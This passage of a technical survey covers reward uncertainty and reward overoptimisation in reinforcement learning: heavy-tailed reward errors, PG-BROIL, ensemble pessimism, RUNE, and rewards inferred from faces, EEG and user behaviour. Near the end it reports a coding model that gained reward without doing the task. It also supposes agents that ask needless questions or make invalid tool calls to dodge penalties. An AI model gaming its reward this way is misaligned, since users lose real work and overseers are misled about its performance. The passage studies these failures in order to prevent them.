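With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with an ever smaller KL divergence by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors. Nearly all its responses stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, no matter how large the required gain or how small the permitted divergence. With a light-tailed error, a policy with a small KL divergence can achieve only a small gain. If the error is also independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

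The theorem shows that a bad policy can score well, but PPO may not find it, because an exploit that occurs once in a billion responses will probably never appear in a training batch. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. On 16,000 text sequences from a chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normally distributed, although its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.

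A light tail doesn't make the KL penalty sufficient, because errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. For example, if the reward model favours long answers, the policy can learn to write longer but less accurate ones without any extreme scores. If the reward might have a heavy tail, capping each response's reward is a simple precaution. Capping only the average doesn't work, because once the average is near the cap, the policy does best by reducing the KL divergence, and it can do so while a few extreme errors keep the average high. GRPO's standardisation limits each response's influence, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

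### Optimising for the worst plausible rewards

If the evidence fits several reward functions, the agent can keep them all, each with a probability. This set of probabilities is called a posterior. Preparing only for the worst reward function is usually too cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a vacuuming robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. Their method, BROIL, maximises

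λ × (average return over the posterior) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the policy's average return under the worst few reward functions. A setting α determines how many count as the worst: with α = 0.95, they make up 5% of the posterior's probability. With λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

BROIL requires a small environment with known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended it to policy-gradient methods, including PPO. Their version, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy and scores the same episodes under every reward function. It finds the reward functions under which the policy does worst, and replaces PPO's advantage with

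w = Σ P(rᵢ) Aᵢ ( λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if rᵢ is among the worst, or λ if not )

Here P(rᵢ) is the probability of reward function i, and Aᵢ is the action's advantage under it. The usual clipping then applies to w. The method requires extra scoring but no extra experience in the environment.

Suppose the cleaning robot can take a shortcut over a rug. Out of ten equally likely reward functions, nine give the shortcut an advantage of +1, and the tenth, in which the rug is fragile, gives it −5. With α = 0.9, only the tenth counts as the worst case. If λ is 1, then w = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so PPO makes the shortcut more likely. If λ is 0.5, the first nine contribute 0.45 and the tenth contributes 0.1 × (−5) × 5.5 = −2.75, so w is −2.3 and PPO makes the shortcut less likely. The sign changes at a λ of about 0.93, where the weight on the worst case is only about 0.07.

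In one experiment, a simulated robot had to collect trash without entering a grey border region. It learned from only three pairwise comparisons of demonstrations, so it was unclear whether people valued the trash or just the white area where it lay. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Bayesian REX is the most informative baseline because it used the same posterior but optimised only the average reward.

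| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the grey region |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The most likely reward function included a small bonus for being in the white area, and the robot mostly collected that bonus. Many other reward functions in the posterior penalised the white area, so an agent that considered the worst cases couldn't rely on the bonus and had to collect trash.

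PG-BROIL also did best in a test with a simulated arm. The demonstrations never entered one region, so the posterior contained both positive and negative rewards for it. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode there, compared with 13.5 for Bayesian REX, and slightly more time at the target. In the Atari game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7. These two tests had only three training runs each.

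Javed and colleagues reported PG-BROIL's results in the trash and *Boxing* tasks for the best value of λ, which favours their method. That value was 0.8 for the trash task and 0.3 for *Boxing*, so λ would need to be chosen again for a new task. With λ near 0, training sometimes became unstable, and in a navigation task λ = 0 was worse than λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases. The reward functions were weighted sums of two or three features chosen in advance, and constructing a posterior for a language model's reward is much harder.

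### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

A common substitute for a posterior is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles with best-of-n sampling and PPO. It introduced three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score response A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all score response B at 1.5. Averaging the scores ranks A higher, by 2 to 1.5, but taking the minimum ranks B higher, by 1.5 to −2. The variance of A's scores is 5, so subtracting a variance penalty from the mean also ranks B higher if the penalty's coefficient is above 0.1. Averaging alone already reduces independent errors. In the DQN example with four actions, averaging five reward models lowers the bias from 1.03σ to 0.46σ. The minimum and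 the variance penalty are pessimistic because they also lower the reward where the models disagree.

The unknown offsets described earlier can make these rules fail. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 5 and 6, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both minima come from the second model, so the first has no influence. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt gives −0.5 and 0.5 for the first model and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. The minimum is then −0.5 for both responses, which reflects the models' disagreement. PG-BROIL has the same problem when it identifies the worst reward functions. Javed and colleagues describe the option of measuring returns relative to the demonstrator's, which removes the offset if the episodes are equally long.

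### An effective reward from a distribution

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution and ask which single number, the effective reward, should replace it in training with a KL penalty. In their pessimistic version, an imagined adversary can change the distribution to make the reward lower, but pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The result is

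r_pess = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where E is the average over the distribution. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp( −μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

r_pess = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with a coefficient of 1/(2β). A very large β gives the mean, and a β near 0 gives the lowest possible reward, which is the minimum rule for an ensemble.

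The optimistic version has the opposite sign, μ + σ²/(2β). It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages this over the possible rewards. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, so uncertainty raises the result. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the pessimistic reward is 1 and the optimistic one is 3. Being Bayesian about the reward therefore doesn't automatically make an agent cautious. A policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty would use μ, without adjusting for uncertainty.

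The normal approximation can be very inaccurate. For response A above, with β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.6 but the approximation gives 2 − 5/0.5 = −8, even though no model scored it below −2. The variance estimate is also poor in small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because such ensembles can't estimate the shape of the distribution any better. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest measures such as CVaR instead.

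Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, but the two can differ. Setting them equal saves tuning another setting, but doesn't show that the resulting amount of caution is right. Because their argument is theoretical, they show what each rule assumes but not which works best.

### Weighting updates by uncertainty

Uncertainty can also change the KL penalty instead of the reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained PPO on

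r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is the reference model and σ² is the variance of the response's score. Doubling a response's probability adds a penalty of 0.07 if the variance is 0.1, and 2.8 if it is 4. The policy can therefore move further where the reward is more certain.

In their most relevant test, ten reward models scored the responses of GPT-2, a small language model, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. They trained 80 policies with the new penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. With the new penalty, 5% of the policies did worse than the reference model, compared with 29% with the ordinary penalty. The average true reward did not differ significantly (0.34 with the new penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one).

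Six further tests used larger language models as judges, and the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell in all of them. The largest drop was from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 29% to 24%. These tests are weaker evidence about overoptimisation because their reward errors were random and centred on 0, unlike the fixed errors that a policy learns to exploit. Each judge gave a range of scores, training used a random score from the range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The new penalty may also have been stronger overall, since a wide range produces a variance well above 1. A control run with an equally strong but uniform penalty would show whether it matters where the penalty falls.

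For GRPO, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adjust the advantage itself. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and the width of the range gives a noise variance nᵢ² for response i. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate s² of the real variation in quality. The advantage becomes

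Âᵢ = s² / (s² + nᵢ²) × (rᵢ − mean of the group) / s

In one example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, a long one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the mean of the four responses is 9. Standard GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. Then s² is about 18, and the correction reduces the long answer's advantage to 0.40. The useful answer's advantage becomes −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more than before. This happens because the formula still compares each score with the ordinary mean, which the long answer has inflated. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean would be a natural way to fix this.

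Pan and colleagues tested how well their reward model's certainty estimates pick out its reliable predictions. On the half of each test set where the estimated certainty was highest, the model's predictions explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in the true scores on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. They have left testing the trained policies to future work, so it is not yet known whether the new advantage reduces overoptimisation.

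### When reward models share an error

The main objection to ensembles is that models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If every annotator preferred longer answers, all the reward models will overrate length, and a pessimistic rule will have no disagreement to penalise. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and others, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but that their members can share failures.

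A simple model shows how much this matters. Let each of K reward models have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the mean's error is

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5σ². DQN's bias with four actions falls only to 0.80σ, compared with 0.46σ for independent errors. The disagreement between the models has an average variance of (1 − ρ)σ², so with ρ = 0.9 it measures only a tenth of the real uncertainty. Taking the minimum doesn't reduce the error the models share, and Hahami and colleagues note that it can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

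One reply is that the models still differ enough to be useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models' scores for one correct answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. Another reply is to make the models differ more, for example by training them on comparisons from different people or starting from different language models. PG-BROIL's posterior goes further because it is designed to include different rewards for anything the evidence doesn't cover, such as the uncertain region in the arm task, but only for features that the designer has listed.

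None of these methods corrects a mistake that is in the evidence itself. If people consistently prefer confident wrong answers, every reward function that fits their choices will reward confidence. Correcting this requires better evidence, including new labels on the policy's current behaviour. An ensemble is therefore best used together with a KL penalty and some fresh labels.

### Seeking uncertain rewards with RUNE

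Pessimism can also prevent learning. If the agent avoids all behaviour whose reward is uncertain, people never see that behaviour and can't correct the reward model's estimate. RUNE, which Xinran Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022 for learning from preferences, instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores to their mean, so the agent tries behaviour on which the reward models disagree. People can then compare clips of that behaviour. RUNE reduces the multiple as training continues.

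Suppose the cleaning robot has a familiar route with a mean score of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding half the standard deviation to each mean gives 1.25 and 1.5, so the robot tries the unfamiliar route. Subtracting half from each mean gives 1.15 and 0.5, so it stays on the familiar one.

RUNE's bonus suits training where mistakes are harmless, as in a simulator, and people will soon label the new behaviour. Without new labels, the bonus only steers the agent towards behaviour that the reward models score least reliably. A pessimistic penalty is better when the reward model is frozen, mistakes are dangerous or the policy is about to be deployed. A project can use the bonus while people are still giving feedback, then switch to the penalty for the final policy. With DQN, the switch also requires relabelling the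 replay buffer to remove the bonus.

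## Rewards read from faces, brain signals and user behaviour

People react to what a machine does even when nobody asks them to rate it. They frown at a robot that takes a wrong turn, rephrase a question that a chatbot misunderstood, or undo an edit. These reactions are plentiful and take no extra effort to give, but they aren't labelled as good or bad, and a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration. The agent has to learn both what a reaction means and which actions lead to good ones. If it mistakes good reactions for bad ones and bad for good, the inferred reward rises while its behaviour gets worse.

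### Learning the meaning without labels

Suppose a smart speaker can play ten kinds of music, and the right one depends on the time of day. Its owner hums when the choice is right and taps the table when it's wrong, but the speaker doesn't know which sound means approval. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, prove that a learner can work this out from interaction alone under three assumptions:

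- The reaction carries information about a hidden reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- Once the hidden reward is fixed, the reaction doesn't depend on the situation or the action. The owner hums in the same way for jazz at breakfast and rock at night.
- Random actions usually fail.

The learner trains a decoder ψ, which turns a reaction into a number between 0 and 1, together with a policy π. Maximising the average decoded reward alone would fail, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every reaction gets a perfect score. The method therefore subtracts the average decoded reward under random actions. The second assumption then gives

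V(π, ψ) − V(random, ψ) = ( V(π) − V(random) ) × Δψ

Here V(π, ψ) is the policy's average decoded reward and V(π) its average true reward. Δψ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. A decoder that always outputs 1 has a Δψ of 0, so it gains nothing.

The product can be large when a good policy is paired with a correct decoder. It can also be large when a bad policy is paired with a reversed decoder, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. Which pair scores higher depends on how often random actions succeed, as the table shows for the speaker.

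| Random choices that succeed | Best policy, hum decoded as 1 | Worst policy, tap decoded as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the owner is easy to please and 80% of random choices succeed, training picks the reversed decoder, which reads success as failure. The speaker then learns to play the wrong music every time, while its decoded reward is 1, the maximum. More data makes this error more certain. With two actions, random choice may succeed half the time, in which case the data don't show which signal means success.

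To train the decoder and the policy together, the algorithm first takes random actions and records each situation x, action a and reaction y. It then looks for the pair that maximises

average of K π(a | x) ψ(y) − average of ψ(y)

where K is the number of actions. The factor K makes up for the fact that random play tries each action only 1/K of the time. After this initial phase, the algorithm alternates between random actions, which supply new training data, and the policy it has learned.

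Clustering the reactions can separate hums from taps, but it can't determine which one means success. Xie and colleagues construct ten tasks in which the reactions to random play look exactly the same, but a different reaction means success in each. Any method that uses only the reactions must fail on at least one of these tasks.

In one experiment, an agent guessed the digit in a handwritten image, then saw an image of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong. It was not told what these feedback images meant. After 60,000 random guesses, its policy was 82% accurate, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the exact reward.

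### Reactions that also depend on the action

The second assumption often fails in practice. If the speaker's microphone picks up its own music, a decoder can use the sound of jazz as the sign of success. Always playing jazz then gets a decoded reward of 1, while random play gets 0.1. This gap of 0.9 is as large as the correct solution's. If the owner sometimes forgets to hum, the correct solution's gap shrinks, and training leads to a speaker that always plays jazz.

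Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, allow the reaction to depend on the action, as long as it doesn't also depend on the situation once the action and the hidden reward are fixed. For each action separately, they train a function f(x) that predicts success from the situation and a decoder ψ(y) that reads it from the reaction. Training maximises

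average of f(x) ψ(y) − (average of f(x)) × (average of ψ(y))

This is the covariance of the two outputs, which is high when they rise and fall together. The sound of jazz is present in every jazz trial, so it can't help. Whether the owner hums does vary with the time of day.

Covariance still doesn't distinguish humming from tapping, because reversing both decoders leaves it unchanged. The method therefore requires knowing whether each action usually fails or usually succeeds under a baseline policy, such as random play. In the experiments every action usually failed, so the algorithm reversed any decoder that labelled more than half of an action's trials as successes. If jazz were right 60% of the time, this rule would reverse a correct decoder, and the speaker would learn to play jazz only when the owner doesn't want it. After checking the decoders this way, the algorithm trains the policy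 on their output.

On 83 large classification datasets, where the reaction contained both the action and the hidden reward, the new method averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 12% for the original method and 58% for a learner given the exact reward. Another test simulated brain scans of a person who imagines one of three digits and then sees the agent's guess. The original method stayed at chance, about 33%, while the new one reached 89% with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise. The simulator used real scans, but no real person reacted to the agent's guesses.

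Both versions cover single decisions with a reward of 0 or 1, and neither set of experiments used PPO or DQN. The decoded reward could replace r in either algorithm, but the proofs wouldn't carry over to longer tasks. In those tasks, a reaction might concern an earlier action, so the method would need a distribution over reaction delays. Each time the decoder was retrained, the rewards stored in DQN's replay buffer would also become out of date.

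### Experiments with faces and brain signals

Experiments with people have mostly avoided the problem of unlabelled reactions by first recording reactions to behaviour that the researchers know to be right or wrong, then training the decoder on those labels. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this with faces. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

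| Study | People | Decoder | Algorithm | Main result | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 17 recorded, 10 new people in the live test | Ranked rewards better than chance (p = 0.002) | Value iteration | Higher return than a random policy with 9 of 10 people | Live |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | AUC of 0.89, or 0.81 when trained on another game | Bayesian DQN | Learned 2.25 times as fast as without feedback | Recorded before training |
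| Kim and colleagues | 12 | Accuracy not reported | SAC | Success rate of 37%, against 22% without feedback | Replayed from a public dataset |

The AUC is the probability that the decoder rates a randomly chosen error as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing gives 0.5.

### Faces

Cui and colleagues had people watch a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers earned or lost the same amounts in dollars, so they had a reason to care. The researchers said only that they were recording the viewers' reactions for research. They then trained a neural network to use the viewers' head movements and facial muscles to predict which of the three rewards had just occurred. The network took no input from the game, so in principle it could be used for other tasks.

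In the live test, the agent knew the three possible rewards but not which object each belonged to. It started by treating all six possible assignments as equally likely and updated these probabilities after each reaction. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5 after a passenger pickup. The agent's belief that passengers are worth +6 rises from 33% to 50%, then to 66% after a second identical reaction. The agent planned as if the most likely assignment were true. This method lets it combine many weak signals, provided the network's mistakes are independent.

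With seven of the ten people, the agent ended up favouring an assignment that leads to the best behaviour, which would happen about one time in three by chance. Each person watched only one episode, and the test was informal because the pandemic forced the researchers to recruit friends and test them at home without pay.

Smiles were among the most common gestures, but they didn't reliably follow either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. The network also failed to learn the advantage or the value of actions from the recordings, although the researchers could calculate both from the agent's known rewards. Cui and colleagues suspect it failed because a person's face looks almost the same from one moment to the next, while the labels differ.

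The network partly transferred to a new task. Fourteen of the same people watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling, and the network scored their recorded reactions. Its ranking of eight robot movements, averaged over all viewers, had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

### Brain signals and a DQN agent

When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic dip called an error-related potential. Xu and colleagues recorded it while five people watched an agent play three games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg, and finding the way through a maze. They built the games in the Atari framework of OpenAI Gym, a standard software toolkit, but made them much simpler than most commercial Atari games. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds.

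The most direct method subtracted a penalty from DQN's reward whenever the decoder detected an error. The agent learned the maze faster with this feedback, but it needed about 2,070 labels per person. At 1.5 seconds per move, one training run would require 52 minutes of watching. The recording sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, so the runs probably reused recorded signals.

The main method needed only about 506 labels. People watched 20 games before training began, and the researchers fitted a Q-function Q_h to their reactions, so that moves without a detected error became likely and the others unlikely. The agent then received an additional reward

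r_h = Q_h(s, a) + t(s) − γ max( Q_h(s′, a′) + t(s′) )

where t is a function of the state that training chooses to keep these rewards small. As in IQ-Learn, subtracting the next state's value prevents double counting. The weight of r_h starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.07 after 300. A method that simply trained a network to predict the error labels did worse with the same recordings.

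The falling weight matters because false alarms become more common relative to real errors as the agent improves. In a separate analysis of 12 people watching the maze game, the decoder correctly classified 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones. At those rates, 62% of detected errors are false alarms if 20% of the agent's moves are wrong, and 89% are if only 5% are wrong. The decoder also detected errors more often when the agent wrongly moved to a new cell (77%) than when it wrongly stayed put (72%), so a correction that assumes one constant error rate wouldn't fit.

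*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu et al., 2020), the group's other paper, proposes one method for using feedback given during training and another for feedback given beforehand. It reports experiments with synthetic and real users.

### Brain signals and a robot arm

Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received the task's own sparse reward plus α(0.5 − p). The decoder used for each of the 12 people was trained on data from the other 11.

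The success rate was highest, at 37%, with α = 0.3. With α = 0.5 it fell to 14%, below the 22% without feedback. The spread was larger than the average in each case, and choosing the best of five weights after seeing the results favours the method. The arm also collided less on average at the highest weight, which Kim and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

A more basic problem is that the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Their recordings came from an earlier experiment in which they watched a different robot. Kim and colleagues fed these recordings to the decoder in sequence but don't explain how they matched each one to what the arm was doing. The result therefore can't show that a person's reactions to the arm would help it learn.

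Kim's (2025) master's thesis from the same project, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, also replayed this dataset and reports performance comparable to training with a detailed hand-designed reward. Its feedback term, 1 − p, is never negative, which creates survival bias if episodes can end early. A term of 0.5 − p instead penalises any action that the decoder rates as probably wrong. Kim chose SAC because, unlike PPO, it can reuse labelled experience and, unlike DQN, it can output continuous movements. Kim based the choice on these general properties rather than a comparison.

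### A score and a hint from the next message

Users react to language-model agents in words. A user who writes "you should have checked the file first" tells the agent both that its last action was wrong and what would have been better. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of information to train agents while people are using them. Its main example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices.

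After each action, a judge model reads what happened next, such as the user's reply, an error message or a test result. It rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the score. The score enters PPO's clipped objective through a GRPO advantage.

If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a short hint. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" gets a score but no hint. When there is a hint, the software adds it to the original prompt and uses the same model to recompute the probability of each token in its earlier response. Suppose a token that begins a command to open the file had a probability of 0.1 without the hint and 0.4 with it. The difference in log-probability is log 4 ≈ 1.39, so training makes that token more likely even when the hint is absent.

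A poor hint can push the model towards text it would never normally write, which makes training unstable. The system therefore compares the model's most likely tokens with and without each of several hints, and keeps the hint with the largest overlap. It also limits the size of the log-probability differences.

Wang and colleagues report that the agent adapted to individual preferences within about 10.3 sessions and learned more efficiently than methods that store memories or skills. They also report better results in general agent tasks than training on scalar rewards alone. But the users in the personal-assistant tests were simulated. A simulated user who complains whenever a preference is violated gives much clearer feedback than a person who fixes the file without replying.

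The judge also has to infer what an ambiguous reply means. Wang and colleagues treat a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, but a user may ask again to compare two answers. Unlike Interaction-Grounded Learning, their method doesn't learn what a reaction means from its consequences, so if the judge consistently misreads a user, the agent will keep training on wrong rewards.

### Keeping feedback in words

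Turning a comment such as "correct but far too long" into a score means deciding whether it is worth 0.3 or 0.7. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) avoids this by including the comment a response received in the prompt and training the model to write that response. After training, users ask for responses that would earn a favourable comment, and the model can train further on new feedback about those responses.

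By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given a comment is proportional to the response's original probability times the probability that it would receive that comment. Suppose two responses are equally likely, and people call the first "clear and correct" 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. A model conditioned on that comment should choose the second 75% of the time. The model can still learn from the longer comment above what correct but overly long responses look like.

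This removes the arbitrary scale but not the ambiguity. If people write "great" after 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, asking for an answer that deserves "great" raises the probability of a good one only from 50% to 53%.

### Training on the behaviour of real users

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described training its Composer model on user behaviour in a cycle of about five hours. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current policy, as PPO and GRPO require. Cursor also reported that the model found ways to gain reward without doing the task.

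Suppose a coding agent gets +1 if the user keeps its edit and −1 if the user undoes it. On a hard task where it succeeds 30% of the time, attempting an edit has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Asking an unnecessary question gets 0, so the agent learns to ask questions instead of writing code. If the software discards conversations that end in a failed tool call, the agent can also avoid the penalty by making an invalid call. Scoring those conversations as failures would fix that problem. Unnecessary questions are harder to prevent, because a penalty for every question would also discourage useful ones.

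### Silence, politeness and convenience

Silence is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to press one key for each correct move in a maze and another for each wrong one. The workers marked only 42% of wrong moves as wrong when moves were 1.5 seconds apart, and only 14% when they were half a second apart. Even in the slower version, a quarter of the workers labelled fewer than half of the moves. Labelling was their whole task, so a missing complaint from an ordinary user is weak evidence of approval.

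Suppose an assistant gives good answers 80% of the time, and users complain about half of the bad answers but say thanks for only a tenth of the good ones. The estimated success rate is 90% if silence counts as success, and 44% if silence is treated as a missing reward and skipped. Counting silence as success also rewards mistakes that users are unlikely to notice.

Polite users may thank the assistant even for bad answers, which makes thanks a weaker sign of quality. If users thank it after 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, thanks are still slightly informative, and a constant correction could restore the reward's scale. But politeness can also depend on the assistant's tone. If users thank it for 90% of apologetic wrong answers and only 70% of blunt correct ones, the inferred reward will be higher for the wrong answers, and training will favour them.

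People also accept work because checking it is tiresome. Suppose users keep 85% of long edits, although only 60% are correct, and 80% of short edits, of which 75% are correct. An agent rewarded for accepted edits will learn to write long ones. Checking whether the code still exists a week later, or whether it passes tests that the agent can't change, gives better evidence, but that evidence arrives late.

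In all these cases the reaction depends on something other than success, which breaks the second assumption of Interaction-Grounded Learning. The 2022 version can handle a reaction that depends on the action, such as the length of an edit, but not one that depends on the situation, as when a beginner keeps an edit that an expert would reject. A practical safeguard is to ask a small random sample of users whether the task succeeded, and to compare their answers with the decoded reward separately for beginners and experts and for long and short edits. Random selection matters because users who volunteer an opinion may differ from those who don't.

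Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system is learning from their faces may change their expressions to manipulate it. They also warn that companies could read people's reactions without consent to make their messages more persuasive.
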